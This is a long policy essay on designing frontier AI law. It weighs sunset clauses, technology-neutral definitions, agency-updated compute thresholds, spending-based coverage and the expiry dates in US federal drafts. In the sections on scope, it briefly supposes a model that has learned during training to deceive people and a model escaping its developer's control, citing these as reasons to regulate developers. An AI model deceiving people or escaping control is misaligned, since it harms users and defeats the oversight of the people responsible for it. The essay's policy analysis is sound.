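Ohm also discusses how precise a law's terms should be. In 2002 Congress wrote a reporting duty for the "DCS 1000 program", the name of one FBI tool for intercepting internet traffic. Ohm considers that too specific and "software" far too general, and suggests "packet-capture device", which is a step or two more general than the product's name. By the same reasoning, "large language model" would be about right for an AI law, since naming one company's chatbot would be too specific and "artificial intelligence" would be too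 general.

### When the law restrains companies

Ohm's technology sunset worked because a powerful party wanted a new law. Once the phrase "numbers dialed" no longer fit the technology, the Justice Department went to Congress for clear authority to monitor the internet. An AI company whose new model falls outside a legal definition has no such motive. It can release the model without meeting the law's duties, and it benefits if the definition gets little attention.

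A fixed date could make up for this by bringing the law back to the legislature even if nobody with influence asked for a change. Fixed dates may therefore be more useful in AI law than in the surveillance law Ohm was writing about.

Ohm's reassurance about lapses applies less well to frontier AI. Because broader rules remain in the background, Ohm accepts that precise surveillance laws will expire. The main background rule is the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches. Courts have left its application to new technology so unclear that government lawyers hesitate before approving a new kind of surveillance. Phone and internet companies also hesitate to help, because their customers might sue. Ohm concedes that without neutral background rules like these, Congress couldn't risk writing specific ones.

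An AI developer faces no constitutional limit of this kind on what it trains. The nearest equivalent is ordinary liability for harm, which only weakly deters a company from risking a disaster too big for it to pay for. Safety advocates who use Ohm's argument need either a permanent, broad law that still applies when the precise one expires or confidence that lapses will be short.

Ohm's distrust of agencies also applies less strongly to frontier AI. Ohm wants Congress to restrain the executive branch because it has a long record of expanding its own surveillance, from J. Edgar Hoover's wiretaps to the warrantless program after 2001. An agency that lowers a compute threshold extends its reach to a few more AI companies, but it doesn't gain the power to listen to people's phone calls.

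### An occasion to strengthen a weak law

Congress has used expiry dates in surveillance law too, and advocates use the renewals to push for changes. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets the government collect foreigners' communications without individual warrants, came up for renewal in 2026. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group that also campaigns on AI safety, wants Congress to renew the power only if it also adds new warrant requirements. When an expiring AI law came up for renewal, safety advocates could likewise demand audits or stronger penalties.

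Safety advocates would have less bargaining power, however. Intelligence agencies badly want Section 702 renewed, so privacy advocates can ask for something in return. With a safety law, the advocates themselves would need the renewal. Most of the companies would be content to see the duties end, so they could demand concessions for supporting it.

Drafters could change this balance in two ways. They could write a federal law that also blocked state AI laws, which would give companies a reason to want it renewed. Or they could keep the duties in force for a time after the expiry date. Section 702 has a similar provision. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *A bad few weeks for mass surveillance*, surveillance certifications that a court approved in March 2026 would stay valid until about March 2027 even if the statute lapsed, although the government couldn't add new targets.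 An AI law could similarly hold companies to their published safety frameworks for a year after it expired.

Ohm describes one case in which a short deadline did bring Congress back. In 2007 Congress gave intelligence agencies wider powers over foreign communications, and because it was acting in a hurry, it limited the law to six months. The law expired before Congress passed a replacement in 2008, which kept the wider powers but used a different legal approach. A weak AI law could be renewed just as easily.

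### Laws as an excuse

A broad, permanent law can make it easier to argue that nothing more needs doing. Thierer, for example, has told Congress that product-defect and consumer protection law already apply to AI. If a statute required developers to take "reasonable measures" against all serious AI risks, officials could cite it whenever a new danger appeared, and companies could cite their compliance with it. Nobody could plausibly argue that a law was enough if it covered only large language models and ended in 2029.

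In its paper, the Tony Blair Institute makes a limited version of this point, warning that calling a narrow statute the "AI bill" would suggest broader action than the government was taking. Bullock comes closer to the full argument, fearing that passing the draft Great American AI Act as written might lock in a "good-but-ultimately-inadequate 2026 governance framework indefinitely", although more capable models may require stronger legislation.

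Bullock worries mostly about the states. California, New York and Illinois meant their laws as foundations for later ones, and the draft would block states from building on them for three years, from 2027 through 2029. State law would stay frozen for longer only if Congress extended that provision or nobody acted after it ended. Bullock doesn't seem to trust an expiry date to solve the problem, and asks instead for a narrower block on state laws and stronger federal powers.

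Bullock is also worried about a fairly detailed bill. Whether a statute is narrow or broad, a legislator who voted for it can just as easily tell voters that Congress has dealt with AI safety. Precise wording makes that claim less accurate, but an expiry date limits how long anyone can make it.

### Keeping options open

Winter and Bullock start from the possibility that within ten years AI will change society as much as the industrial revolution did. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, but any technology with that much military importance will need some government oversight, and competent institutions take years to build. They conclude that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now and spend almost without limit on building the capacity to regulate later.

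They recommend reporting duties, whistleblower protections, government testing of models, better security at the companies, and hiring more experts. Most of this puts little burden on developers. They estimate that one reporting rule proposed by the Biden administration would have required about five companies to each email the government every few months.

This safety argument for a modest first law includes a warning that regulatory systems are harder to change than people expect. But Winter and Bullock would let an agency define "frontier model" and update the definition regularly. They point to SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, which would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its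 base model, and changing the bill's figure would have required a new statute. Winter and Bullock admit that agencies are less accountable than legislatures and that the Supreme Court has been limiting how much power Congress can give them.

This argument also suggests that legislators who want expiry dates but also want to keep their options open should put the dates on the companies' duties and make the testing office permanent. An office that took five years to recruit its staff would be very hard to rebuild after a lapse.

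### Who comes closest to the whole package

In September 2025, U.S. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The bill would require developers of any AI system trained with more than 10^26 operations to take part in a Department of Energy testing program and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Developers who refused couldn't legally release the system and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. Hawley's office presented the bill as a response to risks growing "unchecked and underreported".

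The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it. The Secretary would have 360 days to recommend a permanent system of oversight and would update the plan every year. After seven years the program would end unless Congress renewed it.

The bill is nearly the design the safety case calls for, with a precise trigger, a duty to learn from experience and a forced return to the legislature. But it has two odd features. A developer complies by taking part and supplying information, so it could apparently release a model that did badly in the tests. The expiry date also applies to the testing program, which Winter and Bullock's argument gives most reason to keep.

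Safety advocates have praised the bill for other reasons. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against the development of superintelligence, published a favorable review, *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025). The review predicts that the 360-day plan will create the impetus for Congress to act again, but doesn't discuss the seven-year limit. A permanent law could create the same impetus by requiring a report by a set deadline. Winter and Bullock wrote in April 2026 that Washington had treated proposals like the Hawley-Blumenthal bill as messaging bills with no serious chance of passing.

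Others who want stronger protection tend to treat permanence as a strength. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, praises the whistleblower section of the Great American AI Act partly because it has no sunset. In *The path for federal frontier AI governance*, ARI insists that if private auditors check AI models, the government must always keep the authority to act when they fail. A law that could lapse would not guarantee this.

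### Whether the next legislature will be willing

Expiry helps safety only if the legislators who vote on renewal are at least as willing to act as those who passed the law. Recent history gives little reason to assume they will be. CSIS recounts that in 2023 OpenAI was advocating licenses for AI developers and governments were gathering for a summit on AI safety. The American government later turned against state regulation of frontier AI. President Trump revoked the Biden administration's executive order on AI, and the government eventually abandoned the reporting rule, which had cost little. A federal safety law passed in late 2023 with a two-year limit would have come up for renewal in late 2025, a very bad time to seek it.

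Opposition to AI regulation had limits even then. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. But rejecting a ban on state laws is easier than passing a federal law, and Congress would have had to pass one to restore a lapsed safety statute.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. Bullock reports that senior Trump administration officials then began to take AI risks much more seriously. An executive order set up voluntary government testing of the most advanced models. On June 12 the administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public.

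By August, members of Congress from both parties were proposing oversight of frontier AI, and Fortune's *Congress needs an AI framework now* (2026) described Washington as getting closer every day to a federal framework. *Check Before Launch*, from the center-left think tank Third Way, called for mandatory vetting of models before release. If this trend continues, it is reasonable to hope that the next law will be stronger than the last.

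However, Congress had still not passed a frontier AI law by early December 2026. The June episode also shows that a worried government may act through whatever powers it already has. Bullock notes that Howard Lutnick, whose Commerce Department would run the system in the Great American AI Act, had generally signaled skepticism about AI safety concerns.

Whether an expiry date helps depends on the likely result of the next vote. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a weak law prevents 10 units of harm a year and a strong one would prevent 30. If the weak law is permanent and legislators have a 20 percent chance of strengthening it by a given year, the expected benefit in that year is 14 units. If the law instead expires, with a 40 percent chance of a stronger law, a 30 percent chance of a plain renewal and a 30 percent chance of a lapse, the expected benefit is 15 units. If the chance of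 a stronger law is only 30 percent and the chance of a plain renewal is 40 percent, the expected benefit falls to 13 units, less than under the permanent law.

Expiry is less attractive when the first law is better. If the first law prevents 20 units, keeping it permanently is worth 22 on the same assumptions, while letting it expire is worth 18 even with the more favorable odds. Safety advocates should therefore be more willing to put an end date on a weak disclosure law than on one that is working well.

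Growing public concern makes an expiring law less likely to lapse, but it also makes legislators more likely to strengthen a permanent one, so it helps the safety case less than it seems to. Bullock predicts that as AI risks become harder to deny, states will pass laws that would have been politically unrealistic in 2026, and that prediction doesn't depend on any expiry date. A deadline is most useful when legislators would support a stronger law but are too busy with other things to write one. If they are hostile to the law, they can let it expire without voting to repeal it.

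## The case for lasting rules: broad definitions and updating by agencies

People who want AI rules to expire are counting on legislators to come back and write better ones, and their opponents would rather not rely on that. Some opponents want definitions broad enough to cover systems nobody has built yet. Others want a permanent statute whose numbers an agency can change, or a law that applies to the biggest AI companies whatever they build.

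Most of them agree that precise definitions go out of date. They just think there are safer remedies than letting the law end.

### Equal risks, loopholes and amendments

Supporters of technology-neutral law first argue from fairness. A cyberattack does its victims the same harm whether the model that planned it took 10^25 or 10^27 operations to train. If the law covers only the larger model, it treats two equal dangers differently and favors one company's engineering choices over another's.

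They also expect neutral laws to need fewer amendments. The reasoning, as SCL's *The 'Future-proof' Communications Bill* (2009), an article on British media law, explains, is that if legislators can identify principles that endure, they won't have to change the law whenever a technology becomes obsolete. The article warns against assuming that this is always desirable. But advocates of expiry believe that legislatures rarely repair old laws, and that belief is a reason to want laws that need fewer repairs.

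Neutral laws should also be harder to evade. In *Perverse Innovation*, Burk (2015) uses the title phrase for technology that companies develop to get around a rule. For example, the EU strictly regulates crops modified with recombinant DNA, a technique that makes targeted changes to genes, and in two decades it had approved only one application to plant them. Seed companies turned to exposing seeds to radiation or chemicals, which changes the genes at random, and breeding from the plants that came out well. These crops escaped the strict rules because those rules depended on the technique. Burk sees no sign that they are safer, and companies have had to withdraw some because of raised levels of natural toxins such as cyanide.

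*Dan Burk on Perverse Innovation* (2016), a blog post about Burk's work, adds the example of Chrysler's PT Cruiser, which was designed toLet it qualify as a light truck instead of a passenger car under American environmental rules. It also mentions Grokster and Aereo, which designed their services to avoid copyright liability but failed to avoid it.

The farming example fits heavy rules on AI better than light ones. Seed companies faced something close to a ban. A large AI developer in California has to publish a safety framework and report incidents, which costs very little next to a training run. Building a weaker model just to stay under 10^26 operations would make no sense. If the law required a license or a long wait before release, developers would be much more tempted to do so.

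Instead of a broad law, Burk suggests borrowing the "doctrine of equivalents" from patent law, under which a competitor can't escape a patent by swapping one part of the invention for a known substitute. An AI statute could similarly keep its compute threshold but still apply to developers who replace training compute with a known substitute, such as letting a model work longer on each answer. Burk would let companies benefit from truly new ways around a rule, because society then at least gets an invention. That makes sense for patents and fuel economy, but a safety law may most need to cover truly new ways to build powerful AI.

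### What "neutral" means

Reed's *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality* (2007) observed that people who call for technology neutrality mean different things by it. In the AI debate, the American Enterprise Institute's *As Congress Releases the AI Regulatory Hounds, A Reminder* (2025) concludes from the principle that neither Congress nor the states should regulate AI as such. ITIF's *The AI Act Should Be Technology-Neutral* (2023) accepts special rules for AI where its risks are new. ITIF complained that the draft EU law covered far more than machine-learning systems whose workings people can't interpret, so its version of neutrality called for a scope defined by a technical feature.

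Opinions on the finished AI Act also differ. The Act defines an AI system by what it does, which is to infer from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. Ludvigsen (2025), in *Large Language Models as a (Bad) Security Norm*, calls that definition future-proof and technology-neutral. *Technology Neutrality as a Way to Future-Proof Regulation* finds that the Act became more future-proof where it departed from neutrality, for example in its special rules for general-purpose models.

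Both can be right, because a definition can still cover new systems when the duties attached to it no longer make sense for them. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of New Mexico's House Bill 60, which defined AI broadly enough to include chatbots but required companies to disclose the "factors in the data" used to produce an output. A bank can do that for a credit-scoring system, but nobody can really do it for a model trained on much of the internet. Legislators still have to revisit a law with a broad definition if its duties assume the old technology.

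Koops (2006), in *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?*, treats technology neutrality as a trade-off between making a law abstract enough to last and making it concrete enough to give people legal certainty. The right balance depends on, among other things, how turbulent the technology is and how urgently people need certainty. Frontier AI makes the trade-off unusually hard because the technology changes quickly, which favors abstract wording, but a company about to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training wants to know whether the law will apply. Koops suggests putting abstract and concrete rules at different levels of law and reviewing the mix periodically. The EU does roughly this by letting the Commission adjust the numbers in a statute.

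The legal scholar Brad Greenberg is more skeptical. *Improving Technology Neutrality through Compulsory Licensing* (Linford, 2016) summarizes four problems he found in American copyright law. Legislators can't predict what it will cost to apply an old law to a new technology. The law's scope is broad and unclear, and people may litigate over it for years because Congress assumes that a neutral law needs no updating. Judges also apply the same neutral words differently. Napster, Aimster and Grokster all let people download music without paying, but courts found different grounds for liability, partly because the systems had different designs. Finally, extending old rules to new technology tends to protect established businesses.

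The fuzzy boundary is the hardest of these to avoid in AI law. Linford illustrates it with the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart's question of whether a rule against vehicles in the park keeps out ambulances or baby strollers. A law covering AI that "poses serious risks" would raise similar questions about a weak model that hundreds of hospitals rely on, or a powerful one that its developer has never released.

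Greenberg would have Congress list categories of technology, such as devices for recording video, and extend copyright to anything substantively equivalent. An agency would decide what was equivalent. If a new technology fitted no category, its maker could usually continue by paying a fee set by the agency. Linford agrees with most of Greenberg's criticism but doubts the proposed solution, because narrow categories also have fuzzy boundaries. Copyright owners might also have to wait for the agency to confirm that they had any rights.

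Linford's reply is also a problem for advocates of narrow AI law, because precise wording gives certainty mainly about the technology that legislators had in mind. The term "large language model" is clear enough when applied to a chatbot, but much less clear when applied to a model that steers a robot using camera images and typed instructions.

### Who makes the technical decisions

Supporters of narrow rules mainly reply that vague laws move decisions from legislators to courts and agencies. Almada, in *Technology neutrality in European Union digital regulation*, agrees that this always happens, because neutrality in every sense of the term means that policymakers leave someone else to decide whether and how the technical details matter. Almada thinks the useful questions are who gets that power and what safeguards apply. *Delegating the law of artificial intelligence*, a doctoral thesis,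 uses the same idea to find gaps in competence and legitimacy in EU law on AI.

Broad terms have already produced disputes. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents and 896 academic papers. Most official definitions derive from those of the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, and leave it unclear where an "AI model" ends and an "AI system" begins. The boundary matters when rules set different duties for each. The paper cites Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, which argued that its algorithm was separate from its database of faces. Clearview could keep operating in most of the United States but not in the EU, Canada or Australia, mainly because their privacy laws differ.

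Courts can work out such questions over time, but only after somebody brings a case. An agency can answer them in advance, but its officials aren't elected. A precise statute leaves the decision to elected legislators, so advocates of narrow law are right that neutrality reduces accountability. But legislators can use only what they know when they vote, which is why these advocates want them to vote again.

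Vague rules can also burden small companies more than large ones. *Technology Neutrality in Internet, Telecoms and Data Protection Regulation* (2015) points out that a company knows what to do if the law requires it to install a certain component, but may have to guess which technology will work if the law only specifies a result. Some technology-neutral regulations therefore give examples of technologies that comply. Legislators could do the same for AI by stating a broad duty and listing a few current tests or security measures that would satisfy it. The duty would still apply if the list went out of date.

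### Defining scope by risk

Lawmakers who want a lasting definition still have to choose what to define. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) proposes six requirements for a legal definition. It shouldn't cover things that need no regulation, or miss things that need it. It should be precise and understandable. It should be practicable, meaning that people can apply it with information they normally have. It should also be flexible enough to accommodate technical progress.

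Schuett thinks the term "AI" fails the most important of these. Legislators should ask what risk they want to reduce and then define its main causes: the technique used to build a system, its application, or its capabilities. The table shows which requirements Schuett thinks each kind of definition meets.

| Requirement | The term "AI" | Technique | Application | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
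| Excludes what needs no regulation | No | No | Yes | No |
| Includes everything that does | No | No | No | No |
| Precise | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Understandable | Debatable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Practicable | Debatable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Flexible | Yes | Unknown | Debatable | Yes |

No kind of definition covers everything it should. Definitions based on technique are easy to apply, as supporters of narrow rules say, but nobody knows whether developers will keep using today's techniques.

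Schuett therefore recommends combining several elements, as in a rule for police facial recognition systems based on supervised learning (training on examples that people have labeled). Requiring a system to meet every element excludes harmless systems but also makes the rule easier to escape. For example, this rule wouldn't apply if the police bought a system that had learned from unlabeled photographs. The American state laws combine their tests in this way.

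Capability looks like the best basis for a lasting law on frontier AI, since Schuett considers it precise and flexible. Schuett's examples are simple, such as whether a machine can physically manipulate its surroundings, but expertise in making weapons comes in degrees. Schuett also doubts that anyone can define artificial general intelligence well enough for a statute, and suggests instead defining a precursor such as "an agent's ability to iteratively improve its own performance". That definition is broad enough to cover a chess program that learns by playing against itself.

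Capability tests could also discourage companies from looking for danger. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that if the law covers a company only once its model is found to be dangerous, the company has a reason not to investigate. They add that dangerous properties are likely to arise during training, when they are hardest to measure. In their view, a frontier AI law is largely meant to find out what the risks are, so it should apply before they are known.

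Wang and colleagues would aim rules at uses and impacts instead. A general-purpose model can write children's stories, screen job applicants or draft legal documents, each with different risks. Rules for the model itself therefore have to rely on features such as its size or training compute, which are easy to measure but are often poor indicators of harm. Wang and colleagues call such rules broad in scope but shallow in substance, and would use technical proxies sparingly.

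Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that users can't do much about a model that has learned to deceive people, because the problem arises in training and users can't easily detect it. They also think rules on use can burden far more people. Their example is a Texas bill, HB 1709, which would have required risk plans and impact assessments when AI affected decisions about jobs, loans and similar opportunities. It defined a decision so broadly that a small firm might have needed an assessment to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement.

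Governments can regulate both the model and its uses. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, compares general-purpose models with electricity, which governments regulate both directly and through rules for the products that run on it. It makes sense to regulate an employer's use of AI to address discrimination in hiring. But if a model escapes its developer's control, there may be no user to regulate, so a law against that danger has to apply to the developer.

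### How the EU can move its threshold

Article 51 of the AI Act requires the European Commission to change the compute threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example when algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. The Commission can also add benchmarks and other indicators of capability.

Suppose the Commission decides in January 2027 that the threshold should be 10^26. It consults national experts and adopts a "delegated act" containing the new figure. Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, then have three to six months to object. Under the EU's treaties, an objection needs a majority of all members of Parliament or a qualified majority of governments. If neither objects, the new threshold becomes law, probably before the end of the year, even if legislators were too busy or divided to vote.

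The Commission doesn't need to change the threshold to cover a single model, because it can designate the model as posing systemic risk on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists. An annex to the Act lists what it should consider, including the model's size, training data, benchmark results and number of users. The Commission can amend this list by delegated act too. A company whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk.

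The treaties allow the Commission to change only the "non-essential" parts of a law, so only the legislators can change the definition of a general-purpose model. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, argues that some of the Act's provisions risk locking in particular technologies and business arrangements. The Act assumes a fairly simple chain from the company that makes a model to the one that uses it, but real supply chains are already more complicated, and a new compute threshold wouldn't fix that mismatch.

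Ball and Ramakrishnan make a related criticism that applies to compute thresholds in any jurisdiction. If capabilities come increasingly from other sources, such as the computing power a model uses while answering, training compute will become a worse measure of danger, no matter how often an expert agency updates the threshold. The European Commission can address this by making good use of the other indicators in the EU's system, but that takes more judgment than changing a number.

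### California's yearly advice

California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to SB 53's definitions. Before making its recommendations each year, it has to consider the thresholds in federal law and international standards, and consult academics, industry and open-source developers.

If the first report, due by January 1, 2027, recommended a new threshold, the legislature would have to pass a bill and the governor would have to sign it. California bills normally take effect the following January 1, so the new threshold would apply from 2028 at the earliest, unless the legislature passed it as an urgency measure with a two-thirds vote. A fast European update could take half that time.

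The Californian system keeps the decision with elected legislators, as supporters of narrow rules prefer. It also gives them new advice every year, which an expiry date alone would not. But if they ignore the advice, the old definition stays in force. That is safer than letting it lapse if it is still roughly right, but if it no longer is, updating it would be better.

### What American law allows

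Congress could give a federal agency powers like the Commission's, but it couldn't copy the European safeguard. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let one house of Congress overrule an executive decision. Congress as a whole can still block an agency's rule, but only if the president signs the measure or both houses override a veto. An American agency would therefore be harder to overrule than the Commission.

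Congress can instead require its own approval before an agency's proposal takes effect, as the Hawley-Blumenthal bill does for new definitions. That protects accountability but loses most of the speed, because a deadlocked Congress would leave the old definition in place.

Courts also limit agencies' power under broad statutes. When Congress delegates power to an agency, it has to give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Supreme Court hasn't struck down a federal law for lacking one since 1935, and it rejected another such challenge in 2025. It has been stricter about unclear grants of power. In 2022 it held that an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to decide questions of great economic and political importance, and in 2024 it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous laws.

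These decisions threaten a vague AI law more than a carefully written delegation. An agency that relied on a general duty to "ensure AI safety" to start licensing models would be vulnerable in court. It would be much safer if the law let it change the definition of "frontier model" by regulation and listed what it must consider. The 2024 decision expressly recognizes that Congress may let an agency define a particular term. The legal limits are therefore a stronger reason to write the delegation precisely than to do without one.

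An agency may also fail to use its power. Dickinson describes how American rulemaking has "ossified". So many procedures and legal risks have accumulated that agencies avoid writing new rules and instead use guidance documents and informal enforcement, which are harder for the public to see and challenge. An American agency would normally have to publish a proposal to change a compute threshold, take comments, respond to them and perhaps defend the result in court. Congress could shorten this process by requiring a decision every year and limiting the factors the agency considers.

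### China rewrites without expiry dates

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, has issued a series of narrow AI rules in quick succession, together with other ministries. Rules on recommendation algorithms, such as those that choose videos for a social media feed, took effect in March 2022. Rules on "deep synthesis", which includes deepfakes and other synthetic media, followed in January 2023, about six weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The regulator published draft rules on generative AI in April 2023, softened them after public comments, and had the final version in force by August 15.

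None of these rules has an expiry date, even though the 2023 rules on generative AI are officially "interim measures". Each set stayed in force when the next took effect, so a company that offers a chatbot may have to comply with all three.

China's deep synthesis rules already covered software that writes text or answers questions when the regulator wrote new rules for generative AI. The new rules added duties on matters such as training data. As in New Mexico, the definition covered the new technology before the duties suited it.

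China's experience is evidence that narrow rules can be kept current without a legislative deadline. An agency with wide powers did this in months. But the agency didn't need a vote in an elected legislature, and it had little reason to fear that a court would strike down its rules. It was also mainly concerned with what the public sees and hears, and none of the three sets of rules defines frontier models by training compute. China's record is therefore good evidence of how quickly an agency can write narrow rules, but weak evidence of whether Congress could do the same.

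China's registration process for algorithms has lasted through all the rewriting of its rules. The 2022 rules made companies register certain algorithms with the regulator, and the later rules use the same process. Hadfield notes that China has registration regimes for algorithms and chatbots, while the United States has none specifically for AI.

In 2023, Hadfield, Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed a registry for advanced models. Developers would tell the government in confidence how much data and compute they had used, how they had tested the model and what they knew about its risks. They wouldn't have to meet any safety standard. Commercial customers would have to check that a model was registered, so the government could stop its deployment quickly by suspending the registration.

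The proposed threshold was just beyond GPT-4, then the largest available model, and its authors expected it to change. They chose it because it marked the point where governments could no longer see what companies were building, not because they thought the danger began there. A mistaken threshold would therefore do limited harm, since including a harmless model would only create some paperwork. Hadfield's registry is a good candidate to be made permanent, even if the rules built on it expire.

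The ways of updating a law differ most when the legislature does nothing.

| Design | Who proposes a change | What the legislature must do | If it does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU compute threshold | European Commission | Object within three to six months | The new threshold takes effect |
| California's definitions | Department of Technology | Pass a bill | The old definition stays |
| Hawley-Blumenthal definition | Secretary of Energy | Approve it by joint resolution | The old definition stays |
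| China's AI rules | Cyberspace Administration | Nothing | The new rules take effect |
| An expiring statute | Legislators | Renew or replace it | The law ends |

### Regulating the company

Dean Ball, an AI policy writer who later joined the White House science office, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor, want frontier AI law to apply to companies that spend a great deal on developing AI. This approach would largely avoid defining dangerous models.

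Ball and Ramakrishnan's case starts with o1, a model OpenAI released in September 2024. It did better on many problems when it had more time to work on them, so its abilities depended on computing power used after training as well as during it. OpenAI also released a much smaller version, o1-mini, which beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding but almost certainly fell below a threshold of 10^26 training operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan expected the most powerful models to pass any such threshold within a few years, but they expected many ordinary models to pass it by then too.

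Counting the operations is also harder than it looks. It is unclear whether a model's total should include the computation another model used to generate its training data, training runs that failed and had to start again, or learning that continues after release. The state laws do count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Each state could answer the remaining questions differently, and companies would have a reason to choose whichever counting method kept them under the threshold.

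A company's spending should need less interpretation. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample clause covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. The clause still depends partly on technology, because it has to define which research counts. It refers to training models on large, diverse datasets, "particularly deep neural networks or comparable machine learning architectures", which is loose enough to cover a good deal of technical change.

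A spending test can also cover companies that the revenue test in the state laws would miss. A company with $2 billion from investors and almost no customers could train a very powerful model without being a "large" developer in California. The sample clause would cover that company once it planned to spend more than $1 billion in a year.

Some dangers don't come from any one model. A foreign government could steal a developer's secret training method, or an employee could sabotage its safety systems. Hundreds of small models working together might be as dangerous as one large model, even if each took little computation to train. Ball and Ramakrishnan think a law about companies can address such risks more naturally than a law about models. It also avoids disputes over what counts as a "new" model. The developer could report any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it had found,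 both at regular intervals and before any especially risky decision.

They compare AI with banking. American regulators approve drugs one at a time, and once a drug has left the factory, what the company does rarely makes it more dangerous. A financial product can become risky overnight if the bank behind it fails, so much financial regulation applies to institutions and depends on their size. AI models are more like financial products, because people keep finding new ways to attack them and developers have to keep monitoring them.

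The comparison is weaker on size. A large bank is dangerous partly because so many people and businesses depend on it, and the same is true of a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users. But a model that helps someone make a biological weapon could do enormous harm with only one user, however small its developer.

Ball and Ramakrishnan aren't very worried that companies might try to evade a spending test by dividing their research among subsidiaries. Courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, in banking and labor law for example, and an attempt would be obvious because so few companies work at the frontier.

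They take more seriously the objection that a size test misses small developers with efficient methods. At the rate of improvement that the Reason Foundation cites, a capability that took $1 billion of computation to develop would take $125 million four years later, even if hardware got no cheaper. A size test that would have covered the first company to reach it might therefore miss one that caught up four years later.

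How much this matters depends on which abilities are dangerous. If the main risk comes from new abilities that nobody yet understands, the law should cover whoever is at the frontier, and a spending test does that well. A spending test is also exact without describing how models learn, so it should stay useful longer than a compute threshold and gives legislators less reason to want an expiry date. But if some abilities are dangerous no matter how many companies already have them, the law eventually has to cover companies behind the frontier too. For that case, Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, and they admit they don't have a very good answer to how governments should regulate AI behind the frontier.

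## What would expire under the US federal drafts of 2025 and 2026

Ball has also put a spending test into a draft federal law. The draft's expiry date applies to a temporary ban on some kinds of state AI law, not to the companies' duties.

In June 2026 two members of Congress proposed a law in which nearly all the rules on frontier AI would end after three years. In July they introduced a version without those end dates.

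The effect of a sunset clause depends on what expires. If developers' duties expire, developers no longer have to meet them. If a ban on state laws expires, states can regulate those same developers again. If the agency in charge expires before the duties do, the duties can stay in force with nobody to enforce them.

### A temporary freeze and permanent duties

The *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, which Ball (2025) drafted after leaving the White House, would require two kinds of disclosure. A company that had spent at least $1 billion on frontier AI research and development over the previous 36 months would have to publish a safety framework, including the conditions under which it would stop training or deploying a model. If minors might foreseeably use its products, a company with at least 25 million monthly American users would have to publish a description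 of how it intends its models to behave.

In return, states would face a three-year "learning period". They couldn't adopt or enforce laws that put "new substantive obligations" on how developers train, evaluate or release models in four areas: algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, disclosure mandates and mental health. They could still regulate how people and businesses use AI, and still apply their general laws to it.

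Only the learning period would expire. In *Be It Enacted*, the Hyperdimensional newsletter essay that introduced the draft, Ball describes the disclosures as a modest burden on companies in exchange for three years of preemption. Companies would still have to make the disclosures after those three years, because the other provisions would stay in force "in perpetuity".

Ball would make the freeze temporary because nobody agrees yet on what should replace state law. Ball cites Bullock's point that preemption works best where there is a clear consensus on the right rules, and concedes that AI has none. A freeze of a few years would give people time to look for one.

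The draft doesn't make clear whether the freeze would cover existing state laws. The essay describes the freeze as a ban on enacting state laws, but the draft would also stop states from enforcing them, and it doesn't define what makes an obligation "new". California had already passed SB 53, which mostly requires disclosure. If SB 53 counted as new, the freeze would suspend at least part of it, and three years later California could enforce it again in addition to the permanent federal duties.

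### Five dates in the Great American AI Act

Obernolte and Trahan (2026), in the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, put end dates on almost the whole federal system for frontier AI. Under this discussion draft, five things would end three years after enactment:

- the law establishing the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office in the Commerce Department that would test models and license auditors
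- the Secretary of Commerce's power to write regulations about developers' disclosures
- the duties to publish safety frameworks and report incidents
- the twice-yearly audits of large developers by licensed outside organizations
- the ban on state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models

The protection for whistleblowers has no end date, but it would cover less once the other sections expired. It protects people who report violations of federal law on AI. If the disclosure and audit duties lapsed, an employee who reported that a company had abandoned its safety framework might no longer be reporting a violation.

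Congress would need to change all five dates to keep the whole system. If it extended the disclosure duties but missed the separate date for regulations, companies would still have to publish frameworks, while the Secretary could make only ministerial corrections to the rules. If it renewed the audits but not the center, no office would exist to license the auditors.

The government could probably still collect penalties for violations from before the end date, because an older federal statute preserves liability under expired laws. But it might have trouble proving those violations, because the companies' duty to keep unredacted audit reports for five years is in the draft's section on audits and would end with that section.

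The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of the draft includes only one of the five end dates. In it, the ban on state laws "sunsets three years post-enactment", but the entries for the center, the disclosure duties and the audits include no end date.
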